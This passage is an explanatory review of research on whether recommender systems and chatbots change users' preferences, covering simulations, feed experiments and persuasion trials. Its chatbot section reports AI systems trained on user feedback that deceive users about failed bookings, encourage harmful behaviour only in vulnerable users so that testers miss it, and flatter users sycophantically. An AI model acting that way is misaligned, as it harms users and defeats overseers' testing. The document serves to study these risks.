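Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead multiply each future reward by a discount factor for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of d, an extra g points at every later step forever is worth g × d/(1 − d) points now. If d is 0.9, this is 9g, so influencing the user lowers the total discounted reward if it loses more than 9g points now. At 0.999, the value that Kasirzadeh and Evans used, the limit would be 999g if the episodes never ended.

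Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the break-even argument, which they call Theorem 1. It covers cases that meet several conditions:

- The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
- A particular action can move the person to the second, and after that there is no way back.
- Nothing happens by chance, and the number of possible situations is finite.

The theorem compares average scores per step over an unlimited future, with each step scored by the reward function the person has at the time. If the system can get a higher average after changing the person than any policy could get without changing them, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough.

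The proof works because a one-off cost matters less as the horizon grows. If the averages differ by more than some amount e, the totals over h steps will eventually differ by more than e × h, which outgrows any fixed cost. Even strong initial opposition to the change doesn't alter this result, since it only adds to the fixed cost.

The theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't establish whether a particular training method would find them. "Sufficiently long" could also mean longer than any company's planning horizon or a user's life. The condition that the change be irreversible is also restrictive. Bob falls outside the theorem because he returns to his original self whenever the system stops, although influencing him still increases the system's reward. People may drift back more gradually, in which case the system would have to keep giving up some reward to maintain the change.

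### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

The obvious response is to shorten the horizon. If a system counts only the next few clicks, the gains from changing people should come too late to matter. This helps with some kinds of influence, and Carroll and colleagues identify three separate effects of the horizon that help explain when it works.

Some influence takes time. If it takes a month of videos to turn a casual viewer into a compulsive one, a system trained on single sessions can't learn the whole strategy. A system trained over longer periods could learn more kinds of influence.

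A longer horizon also gives the recommender more time to regain the clicks it loses while changing the user, as with the strong-left user. If the simulation had ended after 10 recommendations, showing seven right-wing articles would have lost more clicks than it gained.

But a longer horizon can account for harm that a shorter one leaves out. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a clickbait headline gets a click today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, so she clicks less tomorrow. Suppose she clicks on ordinary news 30% of the time and on clickbait 50% of the time, but after the first clickbait recommendation she clicks on anything only 10% of the time. A myopic system, which counts only the present step, chooses clickbait because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Over three steps, starting with clickbait gives 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 expected clicks, while showing ordinary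 news every time gives 0.9.

The myopic system in this example has changed the reader for the worse, although it never planned beyond one click. Myopia prevents a system from influencing users now for the sake of later reward, but it also makes the system ignore the later harm from influence that is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They add that a recommender with a longer horizon might give up clickbait and discover how to form addictive habits instead.

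Lengthening the horizon can also make influence more attractive at first and then less attractive. In one constructed example, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9 points, 8 points, 7 points and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, worse than doing nothing at two to five, the best policy at six to fifteen, and worse than doing nothing again from sixteen on. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem at either and might conclude that 10 was safe.

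### Systems that only look short-sighted

Designers can also be wrong about their system's horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that choose each video by its predicted effect on total watch time for the session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The method looks myopic because it makes one choice at a time, but a session's watch time depends on the videos that come later and on how earlier ones affected the viewer. The company repeatedly deploys the recommender, records what happens and retrains the predictor on the new data. Carroll and colleagues point out that each round works like a step in a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, the rounds converge on the policy that maximizes total watch time over the whole session.

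Krueger and colleagues found a stranger failure in a second unit test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. The program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but reduces the next step's reward by one point. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so future rewards counted for nothing and the program should have defected every time. They trained it by Q-learning, without population-based training, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

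Q-learning had credited the program's current move with a point earned by its previous one. The program usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous step too and was now receiving the extra point for that. A recommender's training could make the same mistake. If the recommender has shown someone football for weeks, she may click on football today because of what she was shown earlier, and training could credit those clicks to the latest video alone. The recommender would then act as if it had planned the change in her taste, although its designers had designed it to ignore the future.

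### Did the researchers build in the answer?

A sceptic can object that these simulations prove very little, because the researchers built in the effects they then found. Krueger and colleagues wrote a news environment in which articles change readers, and state that the shift occurs "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule under which opposing articles make partisans click more, then found that a program used it.

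The objection is right about susceptibility, since none of these experiments measured how much recommendations change people. In the illustrative example of the strong-left user, a modest change in her assumed susceptibility reverses the result. If each right-wing article multiplied her click probability by 1.02 instead of 1.1, showing her one would still lose 0.3 clicks but would gain only 0.008 clicks per step. Recovering the loss would take more than 37 steps, and the episode has only 30, so the best policy would be not to try to change her.

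The simulations show that training can produce a strategy for changing users who are susceptible. The Q-learning program had no built-in information that users had opinions, that opposing articles polarized them, or that centrists were immune. It learned its strategy from click counts, even though the strategy included a long stretch of recommendations that looked bad by any short-term measure. The polarization rule didn't guarantee this result, since the program might have failed to separate the effect from chance. The unit tests show that a change in the training method can bring out a behaviour that the loss function had seemed to rule out, and this finding depends even less on how people behave.

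A large commercial system may or may not find such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges towards the best policy. Industrial recommenders, when they use reinforcement learning at all, mostly use deep Q-learning, which has no such guarantee. Real users also differ in more ways than five profiles can capture, they change for reasons unrelated to the app, and the effects may take months to appear. All of this makes influence harder to learn. But a large platform has a lot of data. Telling a click rate of 5.5% from one of 5% with reasonable reliability takes about 31,000 independent observations in each group, which would be a lot for a laboratory but very little for a major video app.

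These experiments date from 2020 and 2023 and used small programs, so they are best read as early demonstrations of a mechanism. In another simulation, by Carroll and others in 2022, the system used users' histories to learn how their preferences change, rather than being given that information, but the users were still simulated. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it remained an open empirical question whether recommenders in actual use learn to exert harmful long-term influence.

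Testing directly whether a real service exploits user tampering would be difficult. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting user tampering if it behaves differently from one trained on people whose preferences can't be changed by recommendations. A researcher can make this comparison in a simulation by deleting the polarization rule and training again, but no company can do the same with its customers. Evidence from real services therefore has to come from measuring whether their recommendations change people, by how much, and for how long.

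## What recommender systems have been shown to do to users

A feed could change what people do, what they believe, how they feel about a party or a policy, or what they want in the long run. Researchers have tested the first three with click records, quizzes and surveys. They have much less evidence about long-run wants, because most experiments last between a few minutes and a few months. Most also concern politics, so they don't show whether a music app changes its listeners' taste.

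### Ratings and rankings in the laboratory

Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, tested whether a displayed rating changes how much people say they like something. In three laboratory experiments, participants saw a rating that supposedly predicted how much they would enjoy a television programme or a joke. The researchers had set some ratings too high and others too low. The ratings participants then gave moved towards the ones they had seen. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the recommender was, so they probably weren't just repeating a number they remembered.

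This fits Slovic's argument that people construct preferences as they answer. But the participants rated each programme straight after watching it, so the experiments don't show whether seeing a high rating would still make someone like the programme more a month later.

A ranking can also affect what people choose. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists. The songs were listed by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that got ahead early were easier to notice and so got further ahead. A few songs dominated, but which ones varied widely between groups that had started under identical conditions. A song's quality, as measured in a control condition, was a poor guide to its popularity. MusicLab measured behaviour, and people may have downloaded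 a song near the top simply because they tried it first.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared what Twitter showed its users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension collected two lists for each of 806 Americans: the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them. Because both lists came from the same person on the same day, and the newest-first list already reflected whom that person had chosen to follow, the difference between the lists shows what the ranking added to the person's own choices.

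Studies like this usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers normally vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 SD moves a case from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 SD. They also expressed more anger (0.47 SD), especially the political tweets (0.75 SD). After reading them, users felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

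Users wanted the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than the newest tweets overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less than the newest political tweets (0.18 SD). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so a company that judged the feed by time spent would have missed that users wanted different political tweets.

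Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed based on people's stated wishes might therefore show them more of what they already believe. But with only about twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

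*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on X, formerly Twitter. In the study, 715 users answered a questionnaire about 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford University, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). The researchers scored the posts in each person's ranked feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts into the ranked feed if they conflicted with a person's values than if they matched them. People engage more with posts they disagree with, and the algorithm gives particular weight to replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that Democrats got more of this provocative content, for unclear reasons.

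Two other studies asked people about the feed as a whole. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values a feed should promote, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with that of their engagement-based feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed should put first.

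These findings are evidence that feeds often fail to serve people's stated preferences, but not that feeds change those preferences, since a feed could annoy someone for years without altering what she wants. Stated preferences may also be inaccurate. For example, people might tell a researcher that they want more serious news than they would ever read.

### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users who got a newest-first feed for three months with users who kept the ranked one.

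The new feed changed what people did and saw, but it didn't detectably change their attitudes. They spent much less time on both platforms, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The new feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, on disagreement over policies, or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Surveys often measure this with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, so someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60.

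Two related experiments on Facebook removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that neither reduced polarization. Although removing reshares had no detectable effect on how people felt, it lowered their knowledge of the news by 0.07 SD, according to Cunningham (2023), who reviewed all three Facebook experiments.

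Cunningham objects to calling these null results "no effect." The experiments lasted about a month and a half on average and could rule out effects on affective polarization larger than about 0.03 SD. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or slightly less than 0.03 SD a year. So the experiments ruled out an effect much larger than an average year's rise, but could have missed a smaller one.

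In another experiment, in 2018, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a month, and an index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham points out that the index included a question about how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would naturally change people's answers to that question. Without it, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. Neither of the two measures of affective polarization changed significantly.

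### Switching the ranking on

The Meta experiment took a ranked feed away from people who may have used one for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching people to a ranked feed and switching them away from one. This was possible because X let its users choose between a ranked and a newest-first feed in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants had been using the newest-first feed beforehand, and the rest the ranked one. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

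The table gives the average effect of each switch in SDs, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

| Measure | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
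| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 25% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on newest-first. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among those who switched, at 41% compared with 33%.

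The ranked feed favoured conservative posts, which were about 20% more likely to appear there than in the newest-first feed, while liberal posts were only 3% more likely. Posts from news organizations were 58% less likely to appear, and posts from political activists were 27% more likely. People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, at the end, their newest-first feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

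A user who started following an activist because of the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts in a newest-first feed. So the Meta experiment may have found no effect from switching the ranking off because the ranking had already influenced whom users followed before the experiment began.

Gauthier and colleagues are cautious about this explanation. People who had chosen the newest-first feed were older, better educated and more interested in news, and may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. Still, the result held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other background characteristics. The switching-off comparison also had about three times as many participants, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. But the evidence that the effect persists comes from two different groups of users. Nobody turned the ranked feed on for one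 group, turned it off again, and then checked whether their new opinions lasted.

It is also unclear how much of the change was in users' preferences rather than their beliefs. Ranking crime or immigration higher among political priorities comes closest to a change in preferences. The view that the Trump investigations undermined democracy is at least partly a belief, and misleading posts could lead someone to adopt it without changing what they want from a legal system.

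### Changing the order of posts

Some researchers have used browser extensions to change feeds without help from the platforms. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,256 X users over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The extension moved those posts down for some people and up for others.

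Northeastern University reports that people who saw fewer of these hostile posts became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, while people who saw more became about 2 points cooler. The extension reordered posts without deleting any, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says users could not notice the change. Since the effect occurred in both directions, people probably didn't feel warmer simply because their feed was tidier.

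A larger and longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The experiment had 9,386 participants and ran for six months around the 2024 election. One method promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and a second also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third showed posts in which politicians or groups took positions that people wouldn't expect from their side. The fourth chose political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, and the fifth added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

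Averaged over all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years in recent decades. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. There were no significant effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Only two methods had a significant effect on polarization individually: adding news, and promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage.

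The polarization result is modest and only just statistically significant. The researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance, and testing that many makes it more likely that one will pass the usual threshold by chance. But all five methods moved polarization in the same direction, and the result is close to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably made the effect smaller.

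The Meta experiments could not have reliably detected an effect as small as 0.027 SD, so the new result is compatible with the earlier null results.

### YouTube and the filter bubble

Critics have long worried that YouTube leads viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones, or keeps them in a "filter bubble" where they see only one side. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025) reports four experiments that tested this with nearly 9,000 participants. Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, using real YouTube videos, and gave some people balanced recommendations and others recommendations slanted towards one side. They then measured participants' attitudes to the policies discussed in the videos.

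Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on those attitudes. This is useful evidence against the idea that a few one-sided videos will radicalize an ordinary viewer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of watching every evening for two years. The researchers also acknowledge that an academic experiment can't reliably detect very small effects, and Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones.

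An audit can also separate what YouTube recommends from what viewers choose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, programmed bots to watch the same videos real users had watched. Some bots then kept following the real user's history, while the "counterfactual" bots followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that copied the user. The difference was largest for users who watched a lot of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, although the home page took longer to adjust.

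The audit suggests that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, heavy viewers of partisan videos have mostly been seeking them out. Milli and colleagues cite other studies that support this, which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. But the audit used bots, which have no opinions that a video could change. It measures what a recommender offers to a viewer with a given history, and can't show whether earlier recommendations helped create real users' taste for partisan videos.

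### Why the results differ

These studies varied in what they compared, for how long, and what they measured.

| Study | Comparison | Length | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Different displayed ratings | One sitting | Stated liking |
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first tweets | One survey | Stated wishes, immediate feelings |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first feed | 3 months | Behaviour, knowledge, attitudes |
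| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first feed | 7 weeks | Behaviour, beliefs, attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | 10 days | Feelings towards parties |
| Stray and colleagues | New rankings or the platform's own | 6 months | Behaviour, knowledge, attitudes |
| Liu and colleagues | Balanced or slanted videos | One sitting | Choice of videos, policy attitudes |
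| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Recommendations or a real user's choices | No human participants | Videos that bots watched |

Part of the explanation is that some attitudes are easier to change than others. Someone who has voted for one party for 30 years is unlikely to feel differently about it after seven weeks, but may not yet have a firm opinion about a new criminal investigation. The X experiment changed opinions about current events but not party loyalty. Milli and colleagues found larger effects than most field experiments, but they asked about feelings right after each tweet and say those feelings may not have lasted.

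*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment that gave young American adults incentives to follow five social media creators during the 2024 election campaign. Following progressive-minded creators shifted people's policy attitudes to the left. Some participants got similar incentives to follow non-political creators, which helped separate the effect of political content from the effect of using social media more. The experiment supports the second half of the explanation for X, that the accounts people follow can change their opinions. A feed that influences whom people follow could therefore affect their opinions long after they have switched its ranking off.

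People's own choices can also make a feed's influence look larger or smaller than it is. Someone who wants partisan videos can find them without recommendations, so removing the recommendations may change little. Over time, though, the feed helps shape what people choose. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their ranked feeds. Earlier ranking therefore partly determined what appeared in the study's newest-first feed, so comparing the two feeds may have understated ranking's total effect.

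Effects that reach everybody are the hardest to measure. Suppose that ranking by engagement teaches people to write angrier posts. If a researcher gives one user a newest-first feed, she still sees angry posts, because her friends are writing for an audience that uses the ranked feed. She also still talks offline with people who use it. She and the control group may have changed by the same amount, in which case the experiment will find no difference.

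Cunningham tried to estimate how much of the effect the Facebook experiments missed, considering how long people had used social media, how much of their feed changed, and whether the feeds of friends and family changed too. He roughly guessed that the total effect on the population could be 10 or 20 times the measured one. If the measured effect were just under 0.03 SD, 20 times that would be almost 0.6 SD, or about half of the 40-year rise in affective polarization.

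Social media may not have contributed much to polarization in the United States, which had been rising for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization rose fastest in the groups least likely to use the internet, and many other countries with social media have had no similar rise. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan content. This evidence is indirect, but unlike experiments on individual users, it covers whole populations over decades.

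### Did optimization produce the changes?

The X experiment provides good evidence that a feed can change its users' opinions. It doesn't show that the recommender learned to change them because users with changed opinions raised its score. The simulated recommenders described earlier did learn to do this, but the evidence that real ones have is much weaker.

There is reasonable evidence for the simpler claim that optimizing for engagement promotes provocative content. Posts in X's ranked feed had, on average, almost five times as many likes as those in the newest-first feed, and Milli and colleagues found that the ranking also favoured anger. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a study that used a browser extension to estimate the effect of toxic posts on engagement, and Stray and colleagues cite the same line of work as causal evidence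 that such posts increase it. A ranking program could learn to favour these posts from users' immediate reactions, even if no user ever changed. If reading angry posts also made people angrier, that would be a side effect.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing the role of the objective. In a controlled experiment, rankings that combined personalization with a reward for engagement increased polarization among the audience and led people to read more extreme content. The experiment doesn't show that changing people improved a system's score, or that training favoured recommendations because they changed people.

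Lerman argues that all these effects have a common cause. Fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so a program that learns from behaviour promotes whatever triggers them. People respond, and their responses become new training data. This account of how a feed and its users could change together is plausible, but Lerman presents it as a research framework, not a finding about any particular platform.

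Some of the field results don't fit the strong claim well. If X's feed made people more hostile because hostility kept them on the platform, less divisive rankings should have reduced the time they spent there. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings reduced use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by about 12, but increased use of X by about 19. X's own ranking therefore didn't keep these desktop users on the platform as long as it could have. The company may have been optimizing for something else, such as replies, or its system may have been far from optimal.

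The cause of the conservative shift on X is also unclear. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects depend partly on its owner's preferences, and Elon Musk had bought the company before their experiment. They also cite earlier research which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners. The algorithm may rank conservative posts higher because they get more engagement, or because somebody adjusted the ranking by hand. People on the ranked feed used X more, but that could be because they liked what they saw, because their interests had changed, or both.

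A platform could test whether training rewards a ranking program for influencing users by training two versions, one rewarded only for immediate clicks and one also rewarded for visits weeks later. After some months, it could offer both groups of users the same posts and see whether their choices differed. If users of the second version had changed more, and came back more often because of it, that would be much better evidence that the training had rewarded influence. None of the field experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit or X varied how the company trained its ranking program.

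## What conversational AI has been shown to do to users

Researchers outside the companies can train a small chatbot and see how it changes when they reward it for approval, whereas they can't retrain Facebook's ranking program. They can also have thousands of people talk to a finished chatbot and measure whether those people's answers change. Neither result establishes the other, because a chatbot might learn to flatter people without changing them, and a very persuasive chatbot might be persuasive only because its operator told it to be.

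Trials with people also measure different kinds of change. Suppose a nurse talks to a chatbot about whether to join a strike. She may come to think a strike would harm fewer patients than she had feared, which is a changed belief. She may vote for the strike, which is a changed decision. Or she may come to care more about her colleagues' pay and less about a quiet life, and still do so after learning all the facts. Only the last is a change in her goals, and it is the hardest to measure.

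### Training a chatbot on thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small LLM (large language model) whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave some of its replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. Training after each round made its replies more like the popular ones and less like the unpopular ones.

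The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

- **Therapy.** A user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. The chatbot learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** The chatbot's booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead.
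- **Politics.** A user's question reveals an opinion. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and similar training also made larger models behave worse, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would resent a chatbot that encouraged their drug use, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. The good judgement of the 98% didn't protect the 2%, because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart and give each group answers its users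 would rate highly. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

Selective behaviour like this is hard to catch because a tester who talks to the chatbot as an independent user will see nothing wrong. The harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers' attempts to prevent the harm worked in only some settings, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

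In three of the four settings, the chatbot didn't need to change what anyone wanted. The therapy users already wanted to take drugs or steal, and they rewarded the chatbot for approving. The advice setting most resembles the simulated news service that polarized its readers, because the chatbot changed what the user did, and the user's experience then affected later ratings. But this strategy worked only because the researchers assumed that users who took the harmful step would enjoy it, an assumption they call unrealistic. They also trained the chatbot over as many as ten conversation steps to see whether it would learn longer strategies. The training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps.

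### When the ratings came from real users

The obvious objection is that language models gave all the ratings. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real people would need to rate chatbots in this way. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

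The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. In the post announcing the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

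This answers part of the objection. Real people's ratings probably helped make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, and tests based on what users liked didn't reveal the problem. But the update combined several changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. An experiment would have trained two versions that differed only in the new signal. The episode also doesn't show that GPT-4o picked out vulnerable users, or that anyone's goals changed during the few days the update was available.

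### What flattering advice does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophancy affects people. They first measured how common it was by giving 11 chatbot models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average. The tests used models available in 2025, so the rates for newer ones may differ.

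The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. In half the conditions, the chatbot approved of people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and in the other half it did not. Afterwards, people rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

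People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In those experiments, neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor whether people believed a human or an AI had written it had a significant effect on either judgement.

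An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. For example, a man who has just quarrelled with an old friend may see no reason to apologize if the chatbot persuades him that he did nothing wrong. The chatbot would then have changed his belief and his decision but not his goal, because he values the friendship as much as before.

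The live experiment compared two chatbots and had no group that thought about the conflict alone, so some of the difference could come from the less sycophantic one persuading people they had been wrong. People also answered straight after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether they still felt in the right a week later or whether they ever apologized.

The experiment helps explain why training might favour sycophancy. In the earlier version of the paper, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to apologize.

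### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Persuasion trials measure deliberate influence. The largest comparison of AI with skilled humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for the policy, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

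The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them about eight more hours of coaching, using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

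| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

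The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed people's minds more.

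Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up. This suggests that the conversations mostly changed beliefs about what a policy would do. Someone who comes to support a new tax because a chatbot says it will shorten hospital waiting times may have wanted shorter waiting times all along. But the agreement ratings reflect both beliefs and preferences, so they can't be used to tell which changed.

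In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Giving more to a children's charity after a good appeal doesn't require a new goal either, since most donors probably cared about children already.

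Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again in September 2026. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people responded, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the experiment, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. Unlike the original experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

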